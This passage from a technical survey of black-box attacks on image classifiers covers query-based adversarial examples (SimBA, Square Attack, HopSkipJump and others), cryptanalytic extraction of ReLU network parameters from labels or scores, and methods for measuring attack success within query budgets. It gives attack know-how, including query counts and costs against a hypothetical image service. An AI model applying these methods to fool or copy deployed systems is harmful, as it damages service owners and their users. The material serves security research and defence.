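where e_i changes only value i. These are finite differences, and they cost 2d queries for a complete gradient, the list of all d slopes. That is 6,144 queries on the image service and 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph. The slopes hold only near x, so an attacker who moves some distance may have to measure them again. ZOO, one of the first score-based attacks, estimated slopes one value at a time in this way.

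Natural evolution strategies use random directions instead. The attacker changes all the values at once in a random direction, records the change in score, and repeats this for n directions. The average of the directions, each multiplied by its change in score, estimates the gradient. This takes n + 1 queries if the attacker compares every result with the same starting image, or 2n if the attacker queries both forwards and backwards along each direction. Mahmood and Rathbun give the version of the formula that uses the starting image in their account of a related attack.

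A query along a random direction gives an attacker no more information than a query that changes a single pixel value. The attacker saves queries by moving before measuring the full gradient, which would work just as well after measuring the slopes for 100 randomly chosen pixel values out of 3,072.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, an attack that changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time by a fixed amount ε. If the score for "cat" falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite change, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another value. It never estimates a gradient, and the code takes fewer than 20 lines.

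SimBA never uses the same value twice, so T accepted steps change the input by an l2 length of at most ε√T. In the main tests ε was 0.2, so a change of length 4 takes at least 400 accepted steps. A larger ε takes fewer queries but makes the change bigger.

SimBA can add wave patterns that spread over the whole picture instead of changing single pixel values. Guo and colleagues tested random directions on a ResNet-50 and found that either adding or subtracting lowered the score for 73% of single pixel values and 98% of slow, smooth waves. Restricting the search to smooth waves cut the median for untargeted attacks on ImageNet from 944 queries to 582. For targeted attacks, the median fell from 7,038 queries to 4,854, but the success rate also fell, from 100% to 96.5%, because some photographs had no suitable change among the smooth waves.

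Square Attack is another random search. Its l-infinity version first covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value up or down by the full amount allowed. It then repaints squares at random positions and keeps a square only if the margin between "cat" and the next class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Mahmood and Rathbun explain that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to square patches. They report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded about as often as a standard white-box attack.

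### What a batch of random directions buys

The calculation below shows how good an estimate from 100 queries is when the photograph has 3,072 values. It assumes an idealised case and does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose the boundary is flat and S is linear nearby. Let g be the unit vector along which S rises fastest, which is also the normal to the boundary. The attacker draws n random directions u_1, …, u_n, with each coordinate taken from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With scores, each query reveals g·u_i, apart from a common factor, and the estimate is

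v = (1/n) Σ (g·u_i) u_i.

The part of v along g is the average of (g·u_i)², which is about 1. In each of the other d − 1 directions the terms average out to zero, but with only n of them, an error of about 1/√n remains. These errors combine to a length of √((d − 1)/n). The cosine of the angle between v and g is therefore about

1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/n), or roughly √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d.

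If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker queries around a point on the boundary and learns just the sign of each g·u_i. The estimate's component along g becomes the average absolute value of g·u_i, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the errors stay the same. The cosine between the estimate and g is then about √(2n/(πd)).

For n = 100 and d = 3,072, the cosine is 0.18 with scores and 0.14 with labels. An attacker who sees only labels needs π/2 times as many directions, or 57% more, to match the accuracy of scores.

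A cosine of 0.18 means that the estimate is about 80 degrees off, but this cosine is still ten times the 0.018 typical of a single random direction. An attacker who follows the estimate crosses the boundary after about 5.6 times r0. If r0 is 0.13, the median that Brendel and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, the change has length 0.73, less than half that of an eight-level shift. Guo and colleagues likewise explain that SimBA succeeds because the attacker does not have to be careful about the direction when the boundary is close.

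Several batches also add up. The forward parts of successive steps all point the same way, while the sideways errors are unrelated and partly cancel. After Q queries in total, the shortest change the attacker can expect to have found is about

r0 √(1 + d/Q) with scores, and r0 √(1 + πd/(2Q)) with labels.

The second formula assumes that the attacker chooses the best step length in every round of HopSkipJump, and it leaves out the queries for binary searches. As multiples of r0, the formulas give:

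| Input | Queries | With scores | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image service (d = 3,072) | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Image service (d = 3,072) | 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528) | 1,000 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528) | 10,000 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

SurFree follows the same pattern. On a flat boundary, finding the best point in one random plane helps about as much as one query with scores, but takes several label queries. SimBA receives scores but uses only whether they rise or fall, so the label formula describes it better, with the number of accepted steps in place of n.

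Measurements by Khine and colleagues allow a partial check of the label formula. For ImageNet-sized photographs, the formula predicts that going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries shortens the change by a factor of 3.1. On six classifiers they tested, HopSkipJump's average change shrank by factors of 2.8 to 6.2. But the predicted lengths are much too short. With r0 = 0.12, the formula gives 0.6 for ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries, while Khine and colleagues measured a median of 3.4. They probably used a differently trained copy of the network, so r0 may differ, but much of the gap must come from real boundaries bending over the long distance between the starting image and x.

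#### Why labels cost more in practice

The 57% figure is also far too low for a comparison with the first generation of attacks. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, three label-only attacks took between 30,000 and 123,407 queries to reach an average l2 length of 6 to 7, while SimBA took 1,665 to reach 3.98.

The calculation assumes the attacker already has a point on the boundary. An attacker who sees only labels has to find a new one by binary search after every step, while an attacker who sees scores can start estimating at x. The label-only search also starts from static or another photograph, where the boundary's direction may be almost unrelated to its direction near x. If the queries run out before the search gets close to x, the attacker is left with a visibly altered image.

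The length of the test steps matters too. If they are too short compared with the error of the binary search, they all land on the same side of the boundary, and the answers give almost no information. If they are too long, the boundary curves too much over the distance they cover. An attacker who can see scores gets a useful number from every test step, whichever side it lands on.

### Searching in fewer dimensions

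According to the formulas, the attacker can also save queries by lowering d. Suppose the attacker draws random directions from a smaller set of k dimensions, and let q be the cosine between g and its projection onto those dimensions. The cosine of the estimate is then about q√(n/k) instead of √(n/d).

If the attacker picks the k dimensions at random, q is about √(k/d), and the two effects cancel. The method helps only if the attacker has reason to expect g to lie mostly within the chosen dimensions. For instance, if an eighth of the image service's dimensions (k = 384) gave q = 0.7, the cosine after 100 queries would double to 0.36.

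Smooth waves are the simplest choice, and they work best on large images. On CIFAR-10, SimBA needed more queries on average with waves (353) than with single pixel values (322).

The directions that Liu and colleagues learned from a different model's gradients also reduced the median l2 length of HopSkipJump's changes against EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier, from 2.05 to 1.40. For Bandits, an attack that uses scores, the median fell from 11.18 to about 2.7 in one test and from 10.55 to about 4.0 in another. The images that supplied the gradients did not have to resemble the target's. In one experiment they were faces, while the target classified birds. Liu and colleagues ran each attack until it had nearly stopped improving, so these medians do not directly measure how many queries the method saves.

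Khine and colleagues' attack, LGC, searches by altering a picture's internal code in an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction blurs details, so LGC reconstructs one picture from the original code and one from the altered code, and adds only the difference between them to the original photograph. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for attacks on classifiers of scenes and faces.

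### Query counts compared

The table lists results for the main methods. The Boundary Attack's 100% success rate means little, because the attack starts from an input that is already misclassified and only has to keep the label wrong. In the rows marked "no limit", the attack ran for a fixed number of queries, and the size listed is the average it reached. For scale, shifting every value of an ImageNet photograph by one level gives an l2 length of 1.5.

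| Method | Oracle returns | Dataset and model | Queries per image | Size of change | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,200,000 (average) | l2 0.12 (median) | 100% | Brendel and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 123,407 (average) | l2 5.98 (average) | 100% | Guo and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 401 (median) | l-infinity up to 0.05 | 12.7% | Wang and colleagues |
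| RayS | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 721 (median) | l-infinity up to 0.05 | 98.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| ADBA, median version | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 273 (median) | l-infinity up to 0.05 | 99.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Natural evolution strategies (QL-attack) | Scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28,174 (average) | l2 8.27 (average) | 85.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Bandits | Scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5,251 (average) | l2 5.00 (average) | 80.5% | Guo and colleagues |
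| SimBA | Scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,665 (average) | l2 3.98 (average) | 98.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| SimBA, smooth waves | Scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,283 (average) | l2 3.06 (average) | 97.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| SimBA, targeted | Scores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 322 (average) | l2 2.04 (average) | 100% | Guo and colleagues |
| SurFree | Label | Ballots, ResNet20 | Up to 10,000 | l2 up to 2 | 50.0% | Acharya and colleagues |
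| Square Attack | Scores | Ballots, ResNet20 | Up to 60,000 | l-infinity up to 16/255 | 99.6% | Acharya and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump (2026 test) | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | l2 4.66 (average) | No limit | Khine and colleagues |
| LGC (2026) | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | l2 2.38 (average) | No limit | Khine and colleagues |

The two figures for the Boundary Attack differ by a factor of ten because the cheaper runs left changes about fifty times as long.

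HopSkipJump's median of 401 queries can only cover the 12.7% of images on which the attack succeeded. That low success rate may understate the method, because Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own attack and judged it by l-infinity, with an allowance of 0.05 per value. A change that uses the full allowance on every value has an l2 length of 19.4. Khine and colleagues found that HopSkipJump reached an average l2 length of 4.66 with the same budget of 10,000 queries, so it may still suit an attacker who only needs a small l2 change.

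Wang and colleagues' results for the other label-only attacks are better for an attacker. Across six ImageNet networks, the median number of queries ranged from 115 to 273 for the best version of their attack and from 295 to 721 for RayS. With a budget of 1,000 queries, their attacks succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%. These figures are consistent with Vassilev and colleagues' estimate of fewer than 1,000 queries.

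Attacks can succeed less often on a real service than in the laboratory. Guo and colleagues used SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, which returned only its top labels and their scores. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the three highest-scoring labels. After 5,000 queries per image, SimBA had succeeded on about 70% of 50 photographs, compared with 25% for a label-only attack.

SimBA's result on CIFAR-10 gives the most direct estimate for the image service. If the service returns all ten scores, about 300 queries should be enough to produce a chosen wrong label with a change slightly larger than an eight-level shift. If it returns only labels, the ADBA and RayS results on ImageNet suggest that an attacker could plausibly need several hundred to a few thousand queries. This second estimate is less certain because ADBA and RayS used a limit of 0.05, which allows shifts of almost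 13 levels, and a limit of 8 levels would make the task harder.

#### Results from 2026

In the newest comparisons, the best attack varies with the classifier. Khine and colleagues gave each attack 10,000 label queries per photograph. On ResNet-50, their own attack, LGC, found the smallest untargeted changes. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, CGBA's changes had an average l2 length of 1.71, compared with 3.10 for LGC and 4.61 for HopSkipJump. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, Sign-OPT did best, with 2.29 compared with 3.08 for LGC. Sign-OPT estimates the normal from whether the boundary gets nearer or farther in random directions.

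LGC's advantage is clearer when the attacker has few queries. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, its average change was 7.3, while HopSkipJump's was 29.0, equivalent to shifting every value by about 19 levels. Targeted attacks remain much harder. Even after 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, LGC's average targeted change was 12.8, equivalent to more than eight levels per value, and HopSkipJump's was 21.6.

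Training a classifier on adversarial examples makes the search harder, but how much harder depends on the attack. Against a vision transformer trained this way, HopSkipJump's average change after 10,000 queries was 11.2 instead of 4.6. CGBA's was 3.4 instead of 1.7, which is still a shift of only about two levels per value.

Acharya and colleagues tried label-only and score-based attacks on the same eight ballot classifiers. Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, had six times as many queries as ADBA, which uses only the labels. Square Attack did clearly better on four of the classifiers, including one where it succeeded on 99.6% of the images and ADBA on 73%. On the other four, both attacks succeeded on close to half of the images. Half of the test images showed filled bubbles and half showed blank ones, so on these four classifiers the attacks may have succeeded on nearly every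 image of one kind and almost none of the other. If so, neither the scores nor the extra 50,000 queries helped with the difficult kind.

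## Recovering a network's parameters from its answers

The strictest goal is a functionally equivalent copy, which an attacker can get by working out the oracle's parameters. This can take fewer than a thousand queries for a linear model, but the attacks published by September 2026 need billions for even a small neural network that returns only labels.

These attacks require both queries and computation. The oracle's owner can count queries, charge for them and cut them off, but cannot limit the computation an attacker does on their own machines. Several of the attacks below need a feasible number of queries but an impossible amount of computation, and much of the progress since 2020 has been in reducing the computation.

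### Linear models

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the input values into a confidence. If the two classes are "cat" and "dog", the confidence for "cat" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where w contains one weight for each of the d input values and b is a constant. An attacker who sees p can reverse the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker knows both x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and b. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that d + 1 random queries will very probably determine all of them. For a two-class model of the image service's photographs, that is 3,073 queries, provided the service does not round its confidences too coarsely. Ten classes take no more queries if the oracle returns every score, because the logarithm of the ratio between any two scores is also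 a weighted sum plus a constant, so each query gives nine equations.

Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on Amazon's service and on BigML, a similar one, using models they had trained in their own accounts:

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (a public dataset) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
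| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Every copy agreed with its original on every test input. Waiting for answers took up most of the time, with each answer taking about a tenth of a second on Amazon and half a second on BigML. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand queries, depending on the subscription, so the largest attack would have cost between $0.40 and $20.

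A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, so there are no linear equations to solve. However, its confidence depends on which training examples followed the same path through the tree. The attacker can therefore treat the confidence as an identifier for the path, and vary the input to find where the path changes.

If a service stops returning confidences, the attack still works but needs more queries. Tramèr and colleagues extended Lowd and Meek's line searches to other kinds of model and obtained copies that matched more than 99% of the input space. For neural networks and linear models with several classes, the searches took up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations. A hundred times 3,073 queries is about 307,000, which would take under nine hours at Amazon's speed.

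### Creases in a ReLU network

The output of a network of ReLU neurons is made up of linear pieces rather than a single weighted sum. Suppose the leaf classifier is such a network. Each neuron in its first layer multiplies the leaf's length by one weight and its width by another, then adds the two products and a constant called the bias. If the result is positive, the neuron is on and passes the result to the next layer. Otherwise it is off and passes on zero.

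The points where the result is zero form a straight line across the sheet of possible leaves. Sixteen neurons give sixteen lines, which cut the sheet into polygons. If the attacker plots one of the network's outputs as a height above the sheet, the first layer produces a surface of flat pieces, with a crease wherever one of its neurons switches on or off.

A first-layer crease is perpendicular to its neuron's weight vector, so an attacker who locates the crease learns the ratios between the weights and the bias. Second-layer neurons also add creases, but these change direction where they cross first-layer creases. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can calculate its outputs for any input. The second-layer creases are straight in terms of those outputs, so the attacker can repeat the method one layer at a time.

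The crease doesn't show the overall size of the weights, but the attacker can choose any size and compensate in the next layer. It also doesn't show which side of it the neuron is active on, which the attacker does need to know. Researchers call the weights recovered from the crease the neuron's signature, and the side on which the neuron is active its sign. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible combinations of signs.

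### Networks that return exact outputs

In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the problem like breaking a cipher. Many ciphers, like neural networks, alternate secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear ones. Their attacker sees the network's raw outputs to high precision, so it can find a crease by moving along a straight line through the input space and looking for a sudden change in the output's slope.

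Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, explain how the attacker then measures the weights. Let f be the output, x a point on the crease of a first-layer neuron with weights a, and Δ a direction. For a small step ε,

(f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)) / ε = g |a·Δ|.

The contributions of all the other neurons cancel because they are linear over such a short distance. The factor g depends on later layers and is the same for every direction. By changing one input value at a time, the attacker learns the size of each weight relative to the others. Changing two values together shows whether their weights have the same sign. The result equals the sum of the two separate results only if they do.

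For photographs with 3,072 values, this takes about 12,300 queries per first-layer neuron (two for each value and two for each of 3,071 comparisons), plus those needed to find the crease. The total grows in proportion to d. In deeper layers, the attacker has to combine several points on the same crease, because the weight attached to a neuron in the previous layer can't be measured at a point where that neuron is off.

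The 2020 attack found the signatures in a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time, meaning that both grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For most networks, though, the attacker then had to try essentially every combination of signs. The largest example had about 100,000 parameters but only one hidden layer (a layer before the output layer), with 128 neurons. The example with two hidden layers had 620 parameters.

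Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exhaustive search in 2024. When a neuron is on, the network's output tends to change faster, because the neuron's changes add to those of the other neurons. They compared the rates of change on both sides of the crease at many points and took the side that was usually faster as the one where the neuron is on. They demonstrated this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, using the 2020 method for the signatures. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* combined the two steps into a complete attack on networks with at most 100 hidden neurons, in which recovering the signatures took most of the time.

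### Networks that return only labels

An attacker with label-only access cannot detect most creases, because the label is the same on both sides. The attacker can find some of them from the decision boundary, which is straight inside each polygon and changes direction where it crosses a crease. On the leaf classifier's sheet, the boundary is a chain of straight segments, and each bend is normally a place where a neuron switches.

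At the Asiacrypt conference in 2024, Yi Chen and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind on ReLU networks. It used a polynomial number of queries, but finding the signs still took exponential time. They tested it only on two-class networks with up to four hidden neurons.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, replaced the exhaustive search with measurements of the boundary's shape. Their attack has four steps:

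1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels. Follow the boundary in a straight line until it bends.
2. Measure which way the boundary faces on each side of the bend. To do this, change one input value slightly and use binary search to find how far another value must move to return to the boundary. With 3,072 values, each side takes 3,071 of these searches.
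3. Compare bends to find those that belong to the same neuron. The two flat pieces of boundary at a bend meet in an edge that lies within the neuron's crease. In three dimensions the edge is a line and the crease is a plane, which could be turned around that line in any direction. A second edge from the same neuron fixes the plane, and so the signature.
4. Find the sign by following the boundary away from the crease on both sides, until it bends again because a neuron in a later layer has switched. This usually happens sooner on the side where the first neuron is on, because the inputs to later neurons change faster there.

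The shorter distance sometimes points to the wrong side, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends. If 55% of the comparisons point to the correct side, about 1,000 comparisons give 99% confidence. At 65%, about 100 are enough.

Carlini and colleagues tested the steps on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons in four layers. On a 256-core machine, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours, and recovering the signs took about 8.5. All the signs were correct, although thirteen difficult neurons needed a second run. The recovered weights were usually accurate to at least 18 binary digits.

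An outside attacker could not have achieved those times. Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's direction from the network's own parameters to save on binary searches. They left out the time for comparing bends, which they expected to take weeks for a million bends, and assumed that every earlier layer was perfectly known. They did not report the total number of queries. The experiment supports the claim that labels contain enough information to recover a network of this size, but it doesn't establish how many queries or how much time an attacker would need.

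### Neurons that rarely switch

For every neuron, the attack must find bends in the decision boundary, which occur where the neuron switches on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that these places can become exponentially hard to find as networks get deeper.

Researchers trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using five random starting points for each dataset. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was most often on and the one that was most often off. The probability that these neurons would switch state fell exponentially with depth.

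If a neuron is on for a random input with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Ito and colleagues collected a million bends from the trained networks and found that each neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to this probability. Bends from a neuron that is off for one input in a million should therefore appear about 250,000 times less often than bends from a neuron that is on for half of all inputs.

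An attacker can safely leave out a neuron that is always off. Leaving out one that is always on makes the weights recovered for later layers wrong, because that neuron keeps sending a signal to the next layer. Ito and colleagues argue that missing a single always-on neuron can stop the attack. If the neuron truly never switches, no number of queries will reveal its crease.

They also offer a partial solution, called cross-layer extraction. A ReLU neuron that is always on passes its weighted sum along unchanged, so its weights combine with those of the next layer. The method recovers this combined effect from the next layer's creases. The copy may have different parameters from the original, but it gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on.

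Whether label-only extraction is polynomial therefore depends on the network and on what the attacker has to recover. Carlini and colleagues' claim holds if a polynomial number of queries finds enough bends for every neuron. Ito and colleagues have good evidence that this fails for some trained networks, at least when the attacker starts from random inputs, but they measured only one family of networks and did not prove that it fails for all deep networks. Even in Carlini and colleagues' much shallower network, a few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but later layers could need millions because some neurons were almost always off. An attacker who only wants to reproduce the network's answers can avoid some of this difficulty.

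### The attacks of 2026

#### Less computation

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much faster way to sort bends by neuron. Carlini and colleagues' method does a slow matrix calculation for every pair of bends. The new method can estimate a signature from each bend separately, then check whether two estimates point in nearly the same or opposite directions. In a test with 2,000 bends, this reduced the sorting time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

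On a network with the same layout as Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered the first layer's signatures in 6.4 hours and 238 of the second layer's 256 in another 4.2 hours. They estimated that the older method would have needed 94 years for the first layer alone. But they also used the network's parameters to find the bends, so these times don't show how long an outside attacker would need.

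Faster sorting does not reduce the number of queries. A smaller test, without inside access, used a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Recovering the signatures of the first layer took 21 million queries, and recovering those of the second took 1.8 billion. In the third layer, 4.9 billion queries recovered the signatures of only 26 of the 64 neurons.

Chen, Tang and colleagues also carried out the first label-only attack on a convolutional network with max pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights across the image, so the attacker can combine bends from different positions. They recovered the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for greyscale images, with 2.1 billion queries in 12.7 hours. An earlier attack on LeNet-5 that used raw outputs needed only 164 million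 queries but took 42 hours.

#### A complete attack using only labels

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks that needs no inside access. Carlini and colleagues had already added a complete attack to an updated version of their paper, but it targeted an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. That network's weights were at right angles to one another, and its designers had adjusted it so that each neuron was on for about half of all inputs. Ito and colleagues explain that this makes the signs much easier to find.

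Their own method finds signs without following the boundary any further. On the side where a neuron is on, its weights contribute to the direction the boundary faces, so the angle between that direction and the neuron's signature varies more from bend to bend than on the other side. The attacker has already measured both directions to recover the signature, so finding the sign needs no new queries. In a test on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron and exact measurements, this method found 506 of 510 signs correctly, compared with 337 for the older method.

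For the complete attack, Ito and colleagues used much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained one network of each depth on MNIST and another on Fashion-MNIST, and recovered every neuron that was on for more than 1% of random inputs. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and about 106 billion for each six-layer network. It used nearly all of these queries to find and measure the bends. Recovering the parameters from the bends took two to five minutes for the four-layer networks and roughly an hour or more for the six-layer ones.

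The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise images. This is strong evidence that the method works, but the researchers did not measure agreement on real images of digits or clothing. A neuron that is almost always off for noise could be on more often for real images, so leaving it out might matter more there.

At a thousand queries a second, 5.3 billion queries take two months and 106 billion take more than three years. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries, they would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million. The counting argument for label-only oracles does not rule out attacks that use far fewer queries. With 64 bits for each of the four-layer network's 13,546 parameters, it gives a lower bound of at most about 260,000 queries.

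Two more hidden layers added only 544 parameters but increased the number of queries twentyfold, because Ito and colleagues collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000. They chose those numbers without testing how few bends would be enough, so the comparison cannot show whether the number of queries needed grows exponentially with depth. It is consistent with their earlier finding that deeper neurons are harder to reach.

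The neural-network results compare as follows:

| Attack | Oracle returns | Network | Queries | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | Exact outputs | 1 hidden layer, about 100,000 parameters | Polynomial | Exponential for the signs |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) | Exact outputs | 8 hidden layers, about 1.25 million parameters | Polynomial | Polynomial |
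| Yi Chen and colleagues (2024) | Label | 2 hidden layers, 4 neurons | Polynomial | Exponential for the signs |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Label | 4 hidden layers, 935,370 parameters | Polynomial if every neuron switches often enough | About 25 hours, with inside access and without sorting bends |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) | Label | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5, 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |
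| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Label | 4 hidden layers, 13,546 parameters | 5.3 billion | Minutes, after finding the bends |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Label | 6 hidden layers, 14,090 parameters | 106 billion | An hour or more, after finding the bends |

### From test networks to deployed ones

Most of these attacks assume the attacker knows the number of layers in the network and the number of neurons in each. Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees raw outputs can find this out during the attack. The attacker guesses a layer's width, starting at one neuron and adding one each time. If the guess is too large, the signatures recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. Shen and colleagues used this method to carry out complete attacks on fully connected ReLU networks, so hiding the layout of such a network offers little protection if the network returns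 exact outputs.

The networks are still very different from those in commercial use. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier labelled only 52% of test images correctly, compared with 95.75% for the one that Jagielski and colleagues copied approximately. Fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, are poorly suited to recognising photographs. LeNet-5 is better suited but tiny by current standards.

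The number of queries also grows with the number of input values. Ito and colleagues' attack used about 265,000 queries per bend on images with 784 values. Most of these went into binary searches along one value at a time, so an image with 3,072 values should need about a million queries per bend. If a network like Carlini and colleagues' required a million bends, the attack would take about 10^12 queries, or more than 30 years at a thousand a second. This is a rough extrapolation, and a more efficient way to measure the boundary's direction could reduce it considerably.

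A service that accepts ordinary image files would also block the attack in its present form, because all the label-only attacks on fully connected networks require the attacker to submit arbitrary real numbers to high precision. Carlini and colleagues tested sign recovery with inputs between −5 and 5, although the network's pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The image service accepts only whole-number pixel levels, so a binary search along one pixel value can locate the boundary only to within one level. The ratio of two such rounded distances gives a direction far too imprecise to reveal a neuron's weights.

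## Measuring what an attack achieves within a query budget

Published query counts describe other people's classifiers, so anyone who needs a figure for a particular classifier has to attack it. For the image service, a test could go like this:

1. Fix the access, the goal, the norm and the largest perturbation size. For example, the attacker sees only labels, any wrong label will do, and no value may move by more than 8 levels.
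2. Fix the query budget, and state whether it applies per photograph or in total.
3. Draw photographs at random from those the service labels correctly.
4. Run several attacks on all of them and count every query, including those spent on finding a starting point and on attempts that fail.
5. For each attack, plot the share of photographs on which it has succeeded against the queries spent per photograph. This plot is the budget-success curve.

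### The terms of the test

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it starts from a correctly labelled image, keeps the change within a set size and reaches a wrong label within n queries. Loosening any of these conditions makes success easier, so two success rates are comparable only if all the conditions match. The survey *Back in Black* includes a framework for checking whether they match, and lists the conditions for the published results it collects.

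Papers do not always compare attacks under the same conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports a 100% success rate with at most 3,500 queries, and compares it with attacks that were allowed up to 10,000. The lower query limit does not make the new attack look better, since it succeeded every time. But its largest change to an input slightly exceeded the limit for the other attacks, which may explain part of its advantage.

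A total query budget is hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs it covers. Shi and colleagues allowed each attack 150,000 queries, which is 15,000 per photograph for an attacker with ten photographs but 150 per photograph for an attacker with a thousand.

The number of photographs also limits how precise the result is. With n photographs and a true success rate p, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.6, that is 4.9 percentage points for 100 photographs and 1.5 for 1,000. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, and found that success rates and average query counts hardly changed across five sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Individual photographs varied a great deal. For some, every attack failed or succeeded only after a very large number of queries. The resistant photographs examined in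 the study lay far from the decision boundary.

### Counting every query

Many attacks work in rounds, and a round can take more than one query. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that an attack may therefore complete fewer rounds than its query budget. *STROKE* (2026) reports "candidate-evaluation rounds", which equal queries only if the attack tests one candidate per round.

Finding a starting point also takes queries, and sometimes an attack never finds one. In a plot of queries per photograph, Zheng and colleagues left out the photographs for which label-only attacks had found no starting point, but recorded such photographs as zero queries for score-based attacks. Including those zeros would lower an attack's average query count, so failing to start would make the attack look more efficient.

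Averages that include failed attempts usually count each one as having used the whole budget. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) used a stricter count for its own attack on spam filters that return scores. The attack gave up after 50 queries, but each failure was counted as 500, the limit set for random search. The attack used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query.

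Against a neural network, with an l1 limit of 10, the attack averaged 16 queries and random search averaged more than 400. Each failed run counts as 500 queries, so at most about 3% of the attack's runs can have failed. The average for random search could come from most runs taking about 400 queries, or from 80% of them failing and the rest succeeding almost at once.

Tuning can use up queries too. In *DeltaBound Attack*, Rossi (2022) tried nine settings of one label-only attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, each with 1,000 queries per image. The average l2 length of the changes ranged from 0.72 to 2.04. An attacker who tried all nine settings on the oracle would use 9,000 queries per tuning image, so the best result applies to someone who has already tuned the attack on another model. A tester who uses poor settings may also badly underestimate the attack.

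### The budget-success curve

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 photographs, with a budget of 10,000 queries per photograph. Attack A fools the classifier on 60 photographs with a median of 200 queries, and attack B on 95 with a median of 900. Both medians cover successes only. These invented counts fit those figures:

| Queries per photograph | Successes of A | Successes of B |
|---|---|---|
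| 100 | 16 | 2 |
| 200 | 30 | 6 |
| 500 | 47 | 24 |
| 900 | 55 | 48 |
| 1,100 | 57 | 57 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 95 |

Judged by the medians, A looks more than four times as efficient as B. A is the better choice with a budget of 200 queries, where it has five times as many successes. The curves cross at 1,100 queries, and by 2,000 queries B has succeeded on 20 more photographs than A.

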